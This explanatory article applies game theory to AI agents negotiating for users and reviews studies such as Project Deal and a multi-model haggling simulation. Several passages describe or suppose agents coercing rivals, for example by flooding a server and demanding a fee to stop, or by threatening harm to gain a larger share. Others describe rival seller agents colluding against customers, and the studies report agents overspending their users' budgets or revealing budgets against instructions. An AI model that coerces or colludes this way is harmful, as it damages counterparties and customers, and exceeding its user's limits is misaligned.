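# Bargaining, coercion and commitment among AI agents

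## What do bargaining, coercion and commitment mean among AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that chooses actions to pursue a goal set by a user or designer. Such agents have started to negotiate with one another on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the AI company ran among its staff in December 2025. In separate runs, the same seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest public model, represented the seller, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

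A $27 price gap on one bicycle might reflect the better model's skill, chance, or something about the seller's position in that run. Telling these explanations apart requires terms that mostly come from game theory and predate language models by decades.

### How two agents bargain

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. On each pass, software gives the model its instructions and the messages so far, the model writes a reply, and the software carries out any commands in that reply. The commands available to the model are its tools, such as posting a listing, accepting an offer or making a payment. Two agents bargain by exchanging messages until they reach a deal or run out of time.

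In Anthropic's marketplace, each employee told Claude in a short interview what to buy or sell, at what price and in what manner, and the answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then messaged each other on Slack and made deals without human approval. Laboratory experiments usually add a scoring rule, which turns the outcome into a number, such as units won or how far the price exceeds the seller's minimum. Whether one model "beat" another depends on that rule. One of Anthropic's participants wanted his colleagues to think he was nice and not a haggler, so an agent that sold his things at low prices might have served him well, even though it would score poorly on price.

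### One hundred units

Suppose two agents, A and B, have 100 units to divide. The units may be dollars, hours of computing time or anything else both their users want more of. If A and B agree on a split, each gets its share; otherwise, both get nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) defines game theory as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. Dividing the 100 units is a game in this sense because each player's result depends on the other's choices as well as its own. A player's payoff is its result expressed as a number. A strategy is a complete rule for playing, such as "ask for 60, then accept anything from 45 up". A set of strategies is an equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

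Suppose both agents name their demands at the same moment, and the deal goes through if the demands add up to no more than 100. A asking for 60 and B for 40 is an equilibrium, since a higher demand from either would prevent the deal and a lower one would give units away. But 50 and 50 is also an equilibrium, and so is 95 and 5. Even 100 and 100, which leaves both with nothing, is an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain anything by lowering its demand alone. So the concept rules out very little here. The economist Thomas Schelling saw the same difficulty in ordinary haggling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he observed that in any deal both sides prefer to no deal, at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it.

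The disagreement point is what each side gets if the talks fail, here 0 for each. The surplus is the total gain that an agreement creates over having no agreement, here 100. If a third agent, C, will pay A 30 without haggling, then A has an outside option, which is the best alternative it can take by leaving the talks. Failure now leaves A with 30 and B with 0, so the surplus shrinks to 70 and A has no reason to accept a share below 30. The online course Game Theory 101 explains that a party with a better outside option gets a better bargain because the other side has to concede more to keep it in the talks. The disagreement point and the outside option can differ. During a strike, for example, the workers' disagreement point is the strike pay they live on while the dispute continues, and their outside option is to take another job.

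A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Going from breakdown to an even split is a Pareto improvement, but going from 60 and 40 to an even split isn't, because A loses 10. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that can't be improved in this way. It includes every split that uses all 100 units, even 95 and 5, so an efficient outcome need not be fair. An experiment that reports only how often agents reached a deal doesn't show how much each agent received.

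### Talk and commitment

Much of what agents write to each other is cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind no one. "My user won't let me go below 70" may be true, but A could write it whether or not it is, so B has reason to discount it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) contrasts talk with moves, in which the mover changes the game itself by visibly taking on a loss or risk, or by narrowing its own later choices.

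A commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later choices so that others can predict what one will do. Suppose A deposits 80 units of its user's money with a third party, to be forfeited if A accepts any share below 70, and B can verify this. Accepting 60 would now leave A 20 units worse off than making no deal. B therefore knows that A will refuse, and the best B can do is take 30. If the deposit were only 50, A would still gain 10 by accepting 60, so B could ignore the commitment. Schelling makes the general point that a commitment works only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain from doing so.

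By the same reasoning, a threat or promise is "credible" if its maker would have a reason to carry it out or no way to avoid doing so, whether or not the maker is sincere.

### Offers, promises, warnings and threats

Agents can phrase almost any proposal as "if you do this, I will do that", but proposals in this form can differ greatly. "You take 40 and I take 60" is an offer, because B can accept the 40 or leave things as they are. "Release the units first and I will send you your 40 afterwards" is a promise. Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party, necessary whenever a deal leaves someone an incentive to cheat, as this one does. "If you insist on more than 70, I will go to C" is a warning, provided that C pays 30, because A is telling B what it would then want to do anyway. "Give me 80 or I will knock your user's website offline" is a threat, if A gains nothing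 from the attack itself and runs some risk in making it.

Schelling distinguishes a warning from a threat by what the speaker would want to do if the other side refused. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them if the trespasser stayed. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would much rather not shoot.

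Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, treats threats as moves that change the conditions under which the target decides, and points out that speakers often leave half of the threat unsaid. In a quarrel over which film to see, for example, "Well, maybe I'll just go home" is a threat that the speaker can deny a moment later. Anyone who counts threats in the transcripts of AI agents has to decide whether to include remarks like that.

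### Where a hard offer ends and coercion begins

Suppose A announces "80 for me, or no deal". A would rather have 60 than nothing, so it would prefer not to walk out, and by Schelling's test the announcement looks like a threat. Yet if B refuses, B loses nothing that it had before A turned up. The attack on the website, by contrast, leaves B worse off than if A had left it alone. Coercion, in the sense that matters for agents, means getting another party to act by threatening to leave it worse off than if it had been left alone.

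Hard bargaining can only change how the surplus of 100 units is split, because a sensible B will never accept less than its disagreement payoff of 0. Coercion can take more than the surplus. If B faces a credible threat of an attack that would leave it with a loss of 50, it does better to give up all 100 units, and up to 50 more from its user's funds, than to suffer the attack.

Philosophers use a similar comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion compares the outcome of a proposal that the target likes less with a baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened. A robber's victim who keeps her wallet gets hurt, which is worse than the normal situation of keeping it unharmed, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's customer who keeps her money gets no holiday, which is what normally happens to people who don't pay for one, so the travel agent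 is making an offer.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on the baseline it is compared with. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events, but he also raised a hard case for this view. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in exchange for some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick chose whichever baseline the slave would prefer. Kiener, in *Coercion*, reports several objections, including one from Zimmerman, who held that even an offer coerces if the person making it has prevented the other from getting something better, for example by offering badly paid work while keeping them from finding any other. Harry Frankfurt objected to the normal baseline on different grounds.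 In his example, as summarized in an ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), a merchant raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a less attractive offer.

Agents could reproduce all of these cases. An agent might flood a rival's server every night and then propose to stop for a fee, or cut B off from a buyer who would have paid 30 and then offer B 10. If the baseline is what B would have had if A had never acted, both sensibly count as coercion and the merchant's case does not. This baseline works less well when B already depends on A, as a shop depends on its supplier, so in those cases an experimenter has to state the baseline in advance.

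Nozick also held that a threat the target defies is only attempted coercion, though others disagree. For experiments, it seems most useful to count the threats agents make separately from the threats that change behaviour.

### Capability and leverage

Capability is how well a model reasons, plans and carries out tasks, measured apart from its bargaining position. Leverage is the advantage an agent gets from that position regardless of its skill, such as a good alternative, time to wait, or the power to harm. People commonly use "bargaining power" to mean both, and Schelling thought the phrase was misleading. He wrote that intelligence, skill in debate and financial resources are "by no means universal advantages" and are often disadvantages. For example, a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, and a threat does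 not work on an adversary too unintelligent to understand it.

Suppose a strong model with an outside option of 30 wins 70 of the 100 units from a weak model with none. We can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from skill, because any model in the stronger position would have had the 30 to fall back on. To measure capability, an experimenter has to hold leverage fixed by giving every model the same goods, alternatives and deadline. Each pair of models should also play both roles, in case the seller or the first speaker has an advantage. To measure leverage, the experimenter puts the same model in both roles and changes the outside option. Anthropic separated capability from leverage by assigning Opus or Haiku to its participants at random in two of its four runs, so that good positions did not go systematically to one model.

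Skill and leverage are harder to separate outside the laboratory, because a capable agent can use its skill to gain leverage. It may find another buyer, or a flaw in the other side's software. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that coercion could become easier and more widespread if AI's offensive cyber capabilities grow faster than defences. An experiment that fixes every outside option in advance does not measure this way of gaining leverage.

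### What differs from human bargaining

Developers can copy software easily, so the same model may be on both sides of a negotiation. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists think this changes what it is rational to do. An agent facing a near-copy of itself can reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, which gives it a reason to cooperate that it would lack with an unrelated agent.

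Agents also consist of code that other programs can read, which may let one agent verify what another will do instead of taking its word. They can also make some commitments that people cannot, such as promising to erase a secret they have learned.

AI agents also differ from people in how fast they respond to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million, whereas a human bookseller would have stopped earlier.

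The user, whom economists call the principal, bears the result of an AI agent's bargaining, as a client does when a lawyer negotiates. Schelling saw an advantage in delegating, because a delegate whose instructions nobody can change in time has a firm position, provided the other side can see this. The same rigidity can do the user considerable harm when the instructions are wrong.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

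Hammond and colleagues classify failures among agents by whether cooperation is desirable and how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite identical objectives, as when A and B work for one user who cares only about the total, but they demand 60 each and get nothing. Conflict is a failure to cooperate when objectives partly differ. Their term covers any such outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, including an overfished lake as well as a war. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, as when A and B are rival sellers who agree on how to divide 100 units taken from their customers.

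The report illustrates miscoordination with its own experiment on two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old in 2025. The researchers trained one copy on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, which require drivers to move to opposite sides of the road for an ambulance. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the model without this training. On conflict, the report cites Piatti and colleagues (2024), who tested how 15 language models shared fisheries, pastures and a polluted environment in a simulation called GovSim. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. The evidence on collusion comes from much simpler programs in a real market. After German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed.

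The numbers for language models are dated, but the classification is relevant to what better models will change. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect this of conflict or collusion, because those problems stem from the agents' incentives, and greater capability may even make them worse. An agent that does not know the least the other side would accept must weigh demanding more against the risk of refusal, however well it reasons.

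## What does game theory say decides who gets the larger share?

Economists long thought that theory could not predict how two parties would divide a surplus. They tended to attribute the division to "bargaining ability", which nobody had defined. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) points out that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, left the division to the players' psychology. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash instead assumed that both sides were equally skilled and asked what would then determine the shares.

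### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two highly rational people who fully know each other's preferences. He listed conditions that a sensible agreement should meet, without modelling the haggling, and proved that only one agreement meets them all. No other available deal may be better for both sides. Two sides in identical positions must do equally well, which is how Nash expressed equal bargaining skill. If the parties would choose a deal from a list, they must still choose it after other deals are removed. Finally, the scale used to measure each side's satisfaction must not affect the agreement.

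Suppose again that agents A and B have 100 units to divide, and that each cares only about how many units it can expect to get. If A's share is x, and d1 and d2 are the disagreement points of A and B, Nash's solution is the x that makes this product as large as possible:

(x − d1)(100 − x − d2)

The Nash bargaining solution picks the split that maximizes the product of what A and B each gain compared with having no deal. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and their disagreement points (what they get without a deal) are 20 for A and 0 for B. An even split gives 30 × 50 = 1,500, and 70 to 30 gives 50 × 30 = 1,500, but 60 to 40 gives 40 × 40 = 1,600, which is the maximum. A gets its 20 plus half of the surplus of 80. Raising A's disagreement point by one unit, or lowering B's by one, adds half a unit to A's share, so A can gain by threatening to harm B if there is no deal.

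To prove this, we rescale both sides' satisfaction so that each gains 1 from the deal with the largest product of gains. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a deal and the first one would have a larger product. All available deals therefore fit inside a symmetric region in which the best equal outcome is 1 for each side. Efficiency and symmetry require that outcome in that region, and it remains the choice when we remove the deals that were never available.

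Attitudes to risk also affect the result. Suppose both disagreement points are 0, but B's user is cautious and would accept a guaranteed 25 units instead of a 50% chance of 100. This preference fits a user whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the units received. The product of the two sides' satisfaction is then largest when A gets about 67 units and B gets about 33. However well B argues, its user gets about 17 fewer units than a user who was not cautious would.

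Nash's conditions do not explain why bargainers would reach his solution. When A and B each name a demand, 95 to 5 is still an equilibrium. Nash's later answer, which Binmore and colleagues set out, was to make both sides slightly unsure how large the total is. Asking for one more unit then brings a small risk that the demands exceed the total. At 95 to 5, A would risk 95 units to gain one, while B would risk only 5. B therefore has reason to ask for more and A to ask for less, until both have the same amount at stake. The economist Rasmusen uses a similar intuition in a model where each side chooses how tough to be. Whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.

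Other theorists, including Kalai and Smorodinsky, have changed Nash's conditions and reached different solutions. Thomas Schelling's *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* argues that rational expectations cannot justify Nash's symmetry condition, and shows how much can depend on rules that look like details. In one example, two players are dividing 100 when a bell rings at midnight. They keep whatever they have agreed on, and the disputed remainder goes back to the house. If A claims 60 and B claims 70, A gets the 30 that B did not claim, and B gets the 40 that A did not claim. Lowering one's own claim helps only the other player, so neither has a reason to claim less than everything, and both end up with nothing.

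### Taking turns

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) set out explicit rules for haggling. Player 1 proposes a split. Player 2 either accepts, ending the game, or refuses and makes a counter-proposal one round later. They can alternate like this forever, but both lose by waiting. In the best-known version, each player has a discount factor, δ1 or δ2, which is the value now of one unit received a round later. A player with a factor of 0.9 loses a tenth of a deal's value by waiting one round, and a player with 0.8 loses a fifth, so a higher factor means more patience.

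Rubinstein looked for equilibria in which every threat is credible, so that a player refuses an offer only if refusing really is at least as good as accepting. Let x be the share that player 1 gets when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 gets when it proposes. Player 2 can refuse and get y a round later, which is worth δ2·y now. Player 1 therefore has to offer exactly that much and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δ2·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ1·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

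x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1·δ2)

With δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%, if it proposes first. If player 2 proposes first, player 1 gets 0.9 times 71%, or about 64%. Player 1 gets the larger share either way because it is more patient. The players agree at once in both cases, but the split depends on how much each would lose by waiting.

Proposing first is worth seven percentage points here, because the responder would lose a whole round's value by refusing. If offers come faster, the responder loses less by refusing, so the proposer's advantage shrinks. The table changes only how many offers fit into a given period, such as an hour, and keeps each player's impatience over that period the same.

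| Offers per hour | Player 1's share when proposing first | Player 1's share when player 2 proposes first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4% | 64.3% | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 69.7% | 66.1% | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 68.3% | 67.6% | 0.7 points |
| No gap between offers (limit) | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0 |

The more patient side keeps its advantage even when proposing first no longer helps. Software agents that exchange offers within seconds should be close to the bottom row, unless a rule or deadline limits the number of offers.

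Patience can also fail to determine the split when offers are very fast. Binmore and colleagues show that if the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have discount factors above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium, because losing one round costs less than conceding one cent. They judge that people usually perceive money more finely than delay. This seems less safe to assume of agents that trade a few indivisible items and answer in seconds.

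The split also depends on how waiting reduces each player's payoff. In another version of the model, a player loses a fixed amount each round instead of a fraction. If player 1 loses 1 unit per round and player 2 loses 2, player 1 gets all 100 units when it proposes first. If the losses are swapped, player 1 gets only 1 unit. Such a small difference in losses decides almost the entire split, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages from any of these models with caution.

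Rubinstein's and Nash's approaches give nearly the same division when the pressure to settle is slight. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, replaced impatience with a chance that the talks collapse after any refusal. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, the chance of collapse is 10%, and a collapse leaves A with 20 units and B with none. A gets about 62 units when it proposes first and 58 when B does. As the chance of collapse falls towards zero, both figures approach 60, which is A's share under Nash's solution.

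An early experiment with language models found the pattern that the game-theoretic model predicts. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two instances of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a long-superseded Google model, haggle over the price of an item. When each side knew the other's limit, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant as the researchers changed the seller's cost. The seller made the first offer and had an advantage. Telling an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly changed the price. The researchers inferred the agents' discount factors from the prices instead of setting them in advance, so the experiment is better evidence for the general pattern than for the model's exact formula.

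### A single offer

In the ultimatum game, A makes a single offer to split the units, and if B refuses, both get nothing. If B cares only about how many units it gets, it accepts anything above zero, so A can offer 1 and keep 99. The proposer also gets everything in Rubinstein's formula when δ2 = 0, because the next round is then worth nothing to the responder, who treats the current offer as the last.

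The same model would therefore get 99 units in one role and 1 in the other. The prediction also depends on what A believes about B. If A knows that B would rather get nothing than accept less than 30, A's best offer is 30. Because B really has this preference, A can't get a larger share by reasoning better.

### When an alternative matters

Suppose A and B are equally patient and exchange offers rapidly, so that each can expect about 50 units. Agent C again offers A 30. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that the split stays even, because A would get less by leaving than by staying and so its threat to leave is not credible. If C offers 70 instead, A would leave, so B has to match the offer and A gets 70. They considered it naive to enter the 30 as A's disagreement point in Nash's formula, which was a common method in economics and would give A 65.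 In their laboratory experiment, their prediction did well compared with the conventional one.

The familiar advice that a better alternative brings a better bargain therefore holds in this model only if the alternative beats what the talks would yield anyway. In the earlier example, the split is 60 to 40 if A would get the 20 units after a collapse that neither side chose, but it remains 50 to 50 if A has to walk out to get them.

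Other experimental evidence is less favourable to the theory. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Munighan, 1993) varied discounting, outside options, the chance of termination and who moved first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and players without an outside option demanded more than predicted. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between situations where the theory predicted bigger differences, so for these participants the models predicted the direction of effects better than their size.

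Small changes in the rules can also change how much an outside option is worth. The result for outside options assumes that a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade that player to stay. Binmore and colleagues report that if a player can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, as in a quick deal by telephone, there are several equilibria, and in some of them "this is my final offer" is a credible threat.

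Their survey also covers a seller with two possible buyers. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, 150 to one buyer and 100 to the other. If the seller announces prices to both at once and offers follow each other rapidly, it gets about 100. If it has to call them one at a time, it gets about 75, the same as if the second buyer did not exist. A selling agent therefore gains little from finding a second buyer if the marketplace does not let the two compete.

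### Private information

The analysis so far assumes that each side knows what a deal is worth to the other. In most real haggling, each side knows only its own limit, which is the seller's cost or the most the buyer would pay. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some worthwhile trades must then fail.

Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer of a single item. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent of each other, and each could lie anywhere in a known range. The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Both sides take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and no outsider subsidises the deal. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure guarantees a trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

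An example from Binmore and colleagues, with two possible values on each side, shows why. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 or 50 and the buyer's value is 10 or 60, with all four combinations equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the cost is 50 and the value is 10. The gains in the other three cases are 10, 60 and 10, so the average gain over all four is 20.

No procedure can complete every worthwhile trade in this example. If one did, a seller whose cost is 0 could act as though it were 50, sell half the time at an average price of at least 50, and so make at least 25 on average. The procedure must leave the low-cost seller at least that much, or the seller will pretend. By the same reasoning, a buyer with a value of 60 could act as though it were 10, and so must also get at least 25. Each of these types turns up half the time, so together they need at least 25 on average, but the trades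 produce an average of only 20.

When the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure completes a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. About 44% of worthwhile trades then fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost. One such procedure is a sealed-bid exchange in which both sides name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a cost of 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with a value of 60 bids about 48, so they miss a trade worth 20 even though neither has made an error.

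In Deng and colleagues' tests without shared information, the agents traded at a rate of around 92%, compared with an upper bound of around 74% in related theoretical models. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the tests used a different setting from those models. The theorem assumes that players exaggerate as far as it benefits them. A plausible explanation for the higher rate is that the agents exaggerated less, which can let them complete more trades between them even though each could have done better for its own user by exaggerating more.

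Private information affects the shares as well as the number of deals. Rubinstein later studied a version with fixed waiting costs in which only player 2 knows its own cost. Suppose each round costs player 1 two units and costs player 2 either one unit or eight. If player 1 thinks the high cost is more than 40% likely, it demands all 100 units, and a player 2 with the high cost accepts. If player 1 thinks the high cost is less than 30% likely, it settles for 1 unit, even if player 2 actually has the high cost. A modest change in player 1's belief therefore reverses the outcome, even when both players' actual costs stay the same. These figures depend on an assumption about how player 1 interprets refusals.

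### Where skill can enter

None of these formulas contains a term for skill. Nash assumed equal skill, and Binmore and colleagues deliberately leave out questions such as how to become a better bargainer. Two fully rational players with the same information work out the same equilibrium, so extra reasoning ability doesn't get either of them a larger share. In these models, a more capable agent can gain only if its ability changes something in the formulas. It might finish other work sooner and so be able to wait, find a buyer who pays more than it would get from the current talks, learn the other side's limit, or convince the other side that it is in no hurry.

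Some versions of Nash's formula include a number for "bargaining power", which raises one side's gain to a higher power than the other's. When Binmore and colleagues derive this number from alternating offers, it reflects how patient each side is, or how each side compares delay with the risk of collapse, rather than skill. Rasmusen's model can also include a parameter for bargaining strength, which produces an uneven split. A modeller can call such a number skill, but unless someone can measure it separately from the result, it is only another way of describing who got more.

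A more serious objection is that real agents are never fully rational. People in bargaining experiments sometimes refuse an offer and then propose a split that gives them less. Language models make basic errors too. In early trials, Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated the lowest price they could accept as a target, and the researchers had to repeat in the instructions that the limit was absolute. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer frontier models still sometimes accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away when no worthwhile deal exists.

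Skill directly affects the shares when players can make mistakes. In the example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, player 2 should refuse anything below 28.6 units. If it would wrongly accept 20, a player 1 that notices this gets 80 instead of 71. Player 1 can also make the mistake of demanding too much. If it demands 75 from a player 2 that reasons correctly, player 2 refuses and offers it 64 a round later, which is worth only 58 to player 1 now.

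The same evidence shows why it is hard to tell patience from competence. Bergemann and colleagues found that models that held out longer tended to get a larger share. But the payoffs in their game do not shrink with time, so a model that concedes early does not spare its user any loss from delay. Conceding early therefore looks more like a mistake than like the impatience in Rubinstein's model.

Irrationality can help a bargainer. An agent that stubbornly insists on 60 can get 60 from a rational opponent that recognises the stubbornness, so a rational agent may pretend to be stubborn. Binmore and colleagues suspect that, in real bargaining, doubts about the other side's rationality matter at least as much as doubts about its preferences. A stronger model could be better at this pretence, but it could also be quicker to work out that giving in to a stubborn opponent is its best reply.

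So the objection shows that skill can matter, but the claim that skill has to work through something else still stands. The models also suggest that, if patience, alternatives and information stay fixed, a strong agent should gain less from its opponents' errors as those opponents improve. For example, at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, player 1 cannot get more than about 71 units, however well it reasons, from a player 2 that knows both factors and refuses anything below 28.6.

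## Do more capable AI models get better deals from weaker ones?

Because language models make mistakes, a stronger model might get a larger share than a weaker one even when their bargaining positions are equal. Since at least 2024, researchers have tested this by having different models bargain with each other under the same rules.

### Haggling over phones, cars and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over consumer products in a simulation. The models ranged from GPT-3.5, already old at the time, to OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Newer models have replaced all nine since the study came out that June.

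The researchers collected the retail prices of 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties, and had another model, GPT-4o, estimate what each had cost the seller. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the cost. The buyer had a budget and made the first offer, and the two then took turns for up to 30 rounds. GPT-4o read the messages, noted the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted it. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over 50 of the products at five budget levels, for a total of 250 negotiations per pairing.

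o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and was exceptionally good at holding its price as a seller, while GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall. But o3 closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 made the most money as a seller by combining good prices with frequent sales. GPT-4.1's total profit was 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5, and R1's was 12 times. These multiples are large partly because GPT-3.5 sold often but at very thin margins. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but made few sales. Someone with one item to sell could therefore reasonably rank these models differently from someone with many.

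The average discount depended much more on which model was selling than on which was buying. It varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. GPT-3.5 therefore gave weak buyers nearly as large a discount as strong ones, which suggests that its discounts were due more to its own tendency to concede than to the buyers' skill. The rules may also have contributed, because only the seller was told how far the price could fall.

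To measure the gap between models in money, Zhu and colleagues treated R1 bargaining with itself as an even match, then replaced one side with a weaker model. They compared only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Weaker model | Change in price when it buys from R1 | Change in price when it sells to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1% | −14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1% | −6.9% |

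The last column shows changes in the sale price, which the study describes as lost earnings. The percentage loss of profit is larger. If a seller paid 80 for something and would have sold it for 94, a price 14% lower is about 81, which leaves a profit of 1 instead of 14. The averages also reflect houses far more than phones, since the average price in the even match was about $1.4 million.

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so the researchers also ran a tournament among six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The versions ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and higher prices as sellers, both against each other and against R1.

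### Deals that broke the user's limits

Some agents lost their users money by breaking instructions, even without a skilled opponent. Buyers were instructed to reject any price above their budget, and sellers any price below cost. Qwen2.5-7B broke the first rule in 11.8% of cases and the second in 7.9%. GPT-3.5 broke each in about 6%. The stronger models did much better, but better hagglers weren't always more obedient. As a buyer, o3 exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini, although a model that closes few deals has fewer chances to overspend.

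Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives an example from the study. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent committed the buyer to paying $900, which was 10% below the normal price but $400 more than the buyer wanted to spend.

The researchers deliberately provoked many of these failures. The lowest budget they gave buyers was 80% of the seller's cost, so no deal could satisfy both sides and the right move was to walk away. At that budget, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time. Even o4-mini, which never sold below cost at any other budget level, occasionally did so at this one. Weaker buyers sometimes made the opposite mistake and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out.

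Large budgets also led some buyers to overpay. Some told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary. The seller then based its offers on that figure, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this. More generally, agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was almost nine percentage points larger at the best budget level than at the worst, even though the goods and the instruction to get the lowest price stayed the same.

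Zhu and colleagues used simple prompts and did not tune them, so a careful developer could probably prevent some of these errors. Software can also check a price against a budget before paying. That check would stop the $900 iPhone purchase, but it would not help a user whose agent pays $490 when it could have paid $400.

### Project Deal

Unlike simulated phone sales, the market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, and described in April 2026, involved things that people owned and wanted. Its 69 participants were all employees at the company's San Francisco office, and each agent had $100 to spend. Participants later received that sum as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

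The company ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants did not learn which market counted, or how the markets differed, until after they took a survey.

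The p-value in the table below is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
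| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Two extra deals is a sizeable effect, since the average participant made about 5.4 deals in the market that counted. The estimate compares each person's results in the two mixed markets, so it depends on the people whose model changed between them, of whom Anthropic counted 28. Opus users' listed items were also more likely to sell, but that effect just misses statistical significance. The evidence is therefore stronger that Opus users made more deals in total than that their items were more likely to sell.

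The price estimates use all 782 deals from the four markets, comparing what the same item sold for in different markets and separating the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. The average price was $20.05, so the differences come to 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers. A simpler comparison, limited to the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, found a gap of $3.64 in favour of Opus.

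The company also reports that prices averaged $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two averages cover different goods. The estimated effect is the better guide to what a Haiku buyer loses.

A stronger model can get a better deal without persuading anyone, as the sale of a lab-grown ruby shows. Opus asked $60 for it, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Some of the difference came from the higher opening price, and some from competition among buyers, which is a form of leverage. The company acknowledges a related problem with its price estimates, which is that the models influenced which deals took place. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates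 overstate its skill in haggling over a given item, though the user gets the same money either way.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had both models in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

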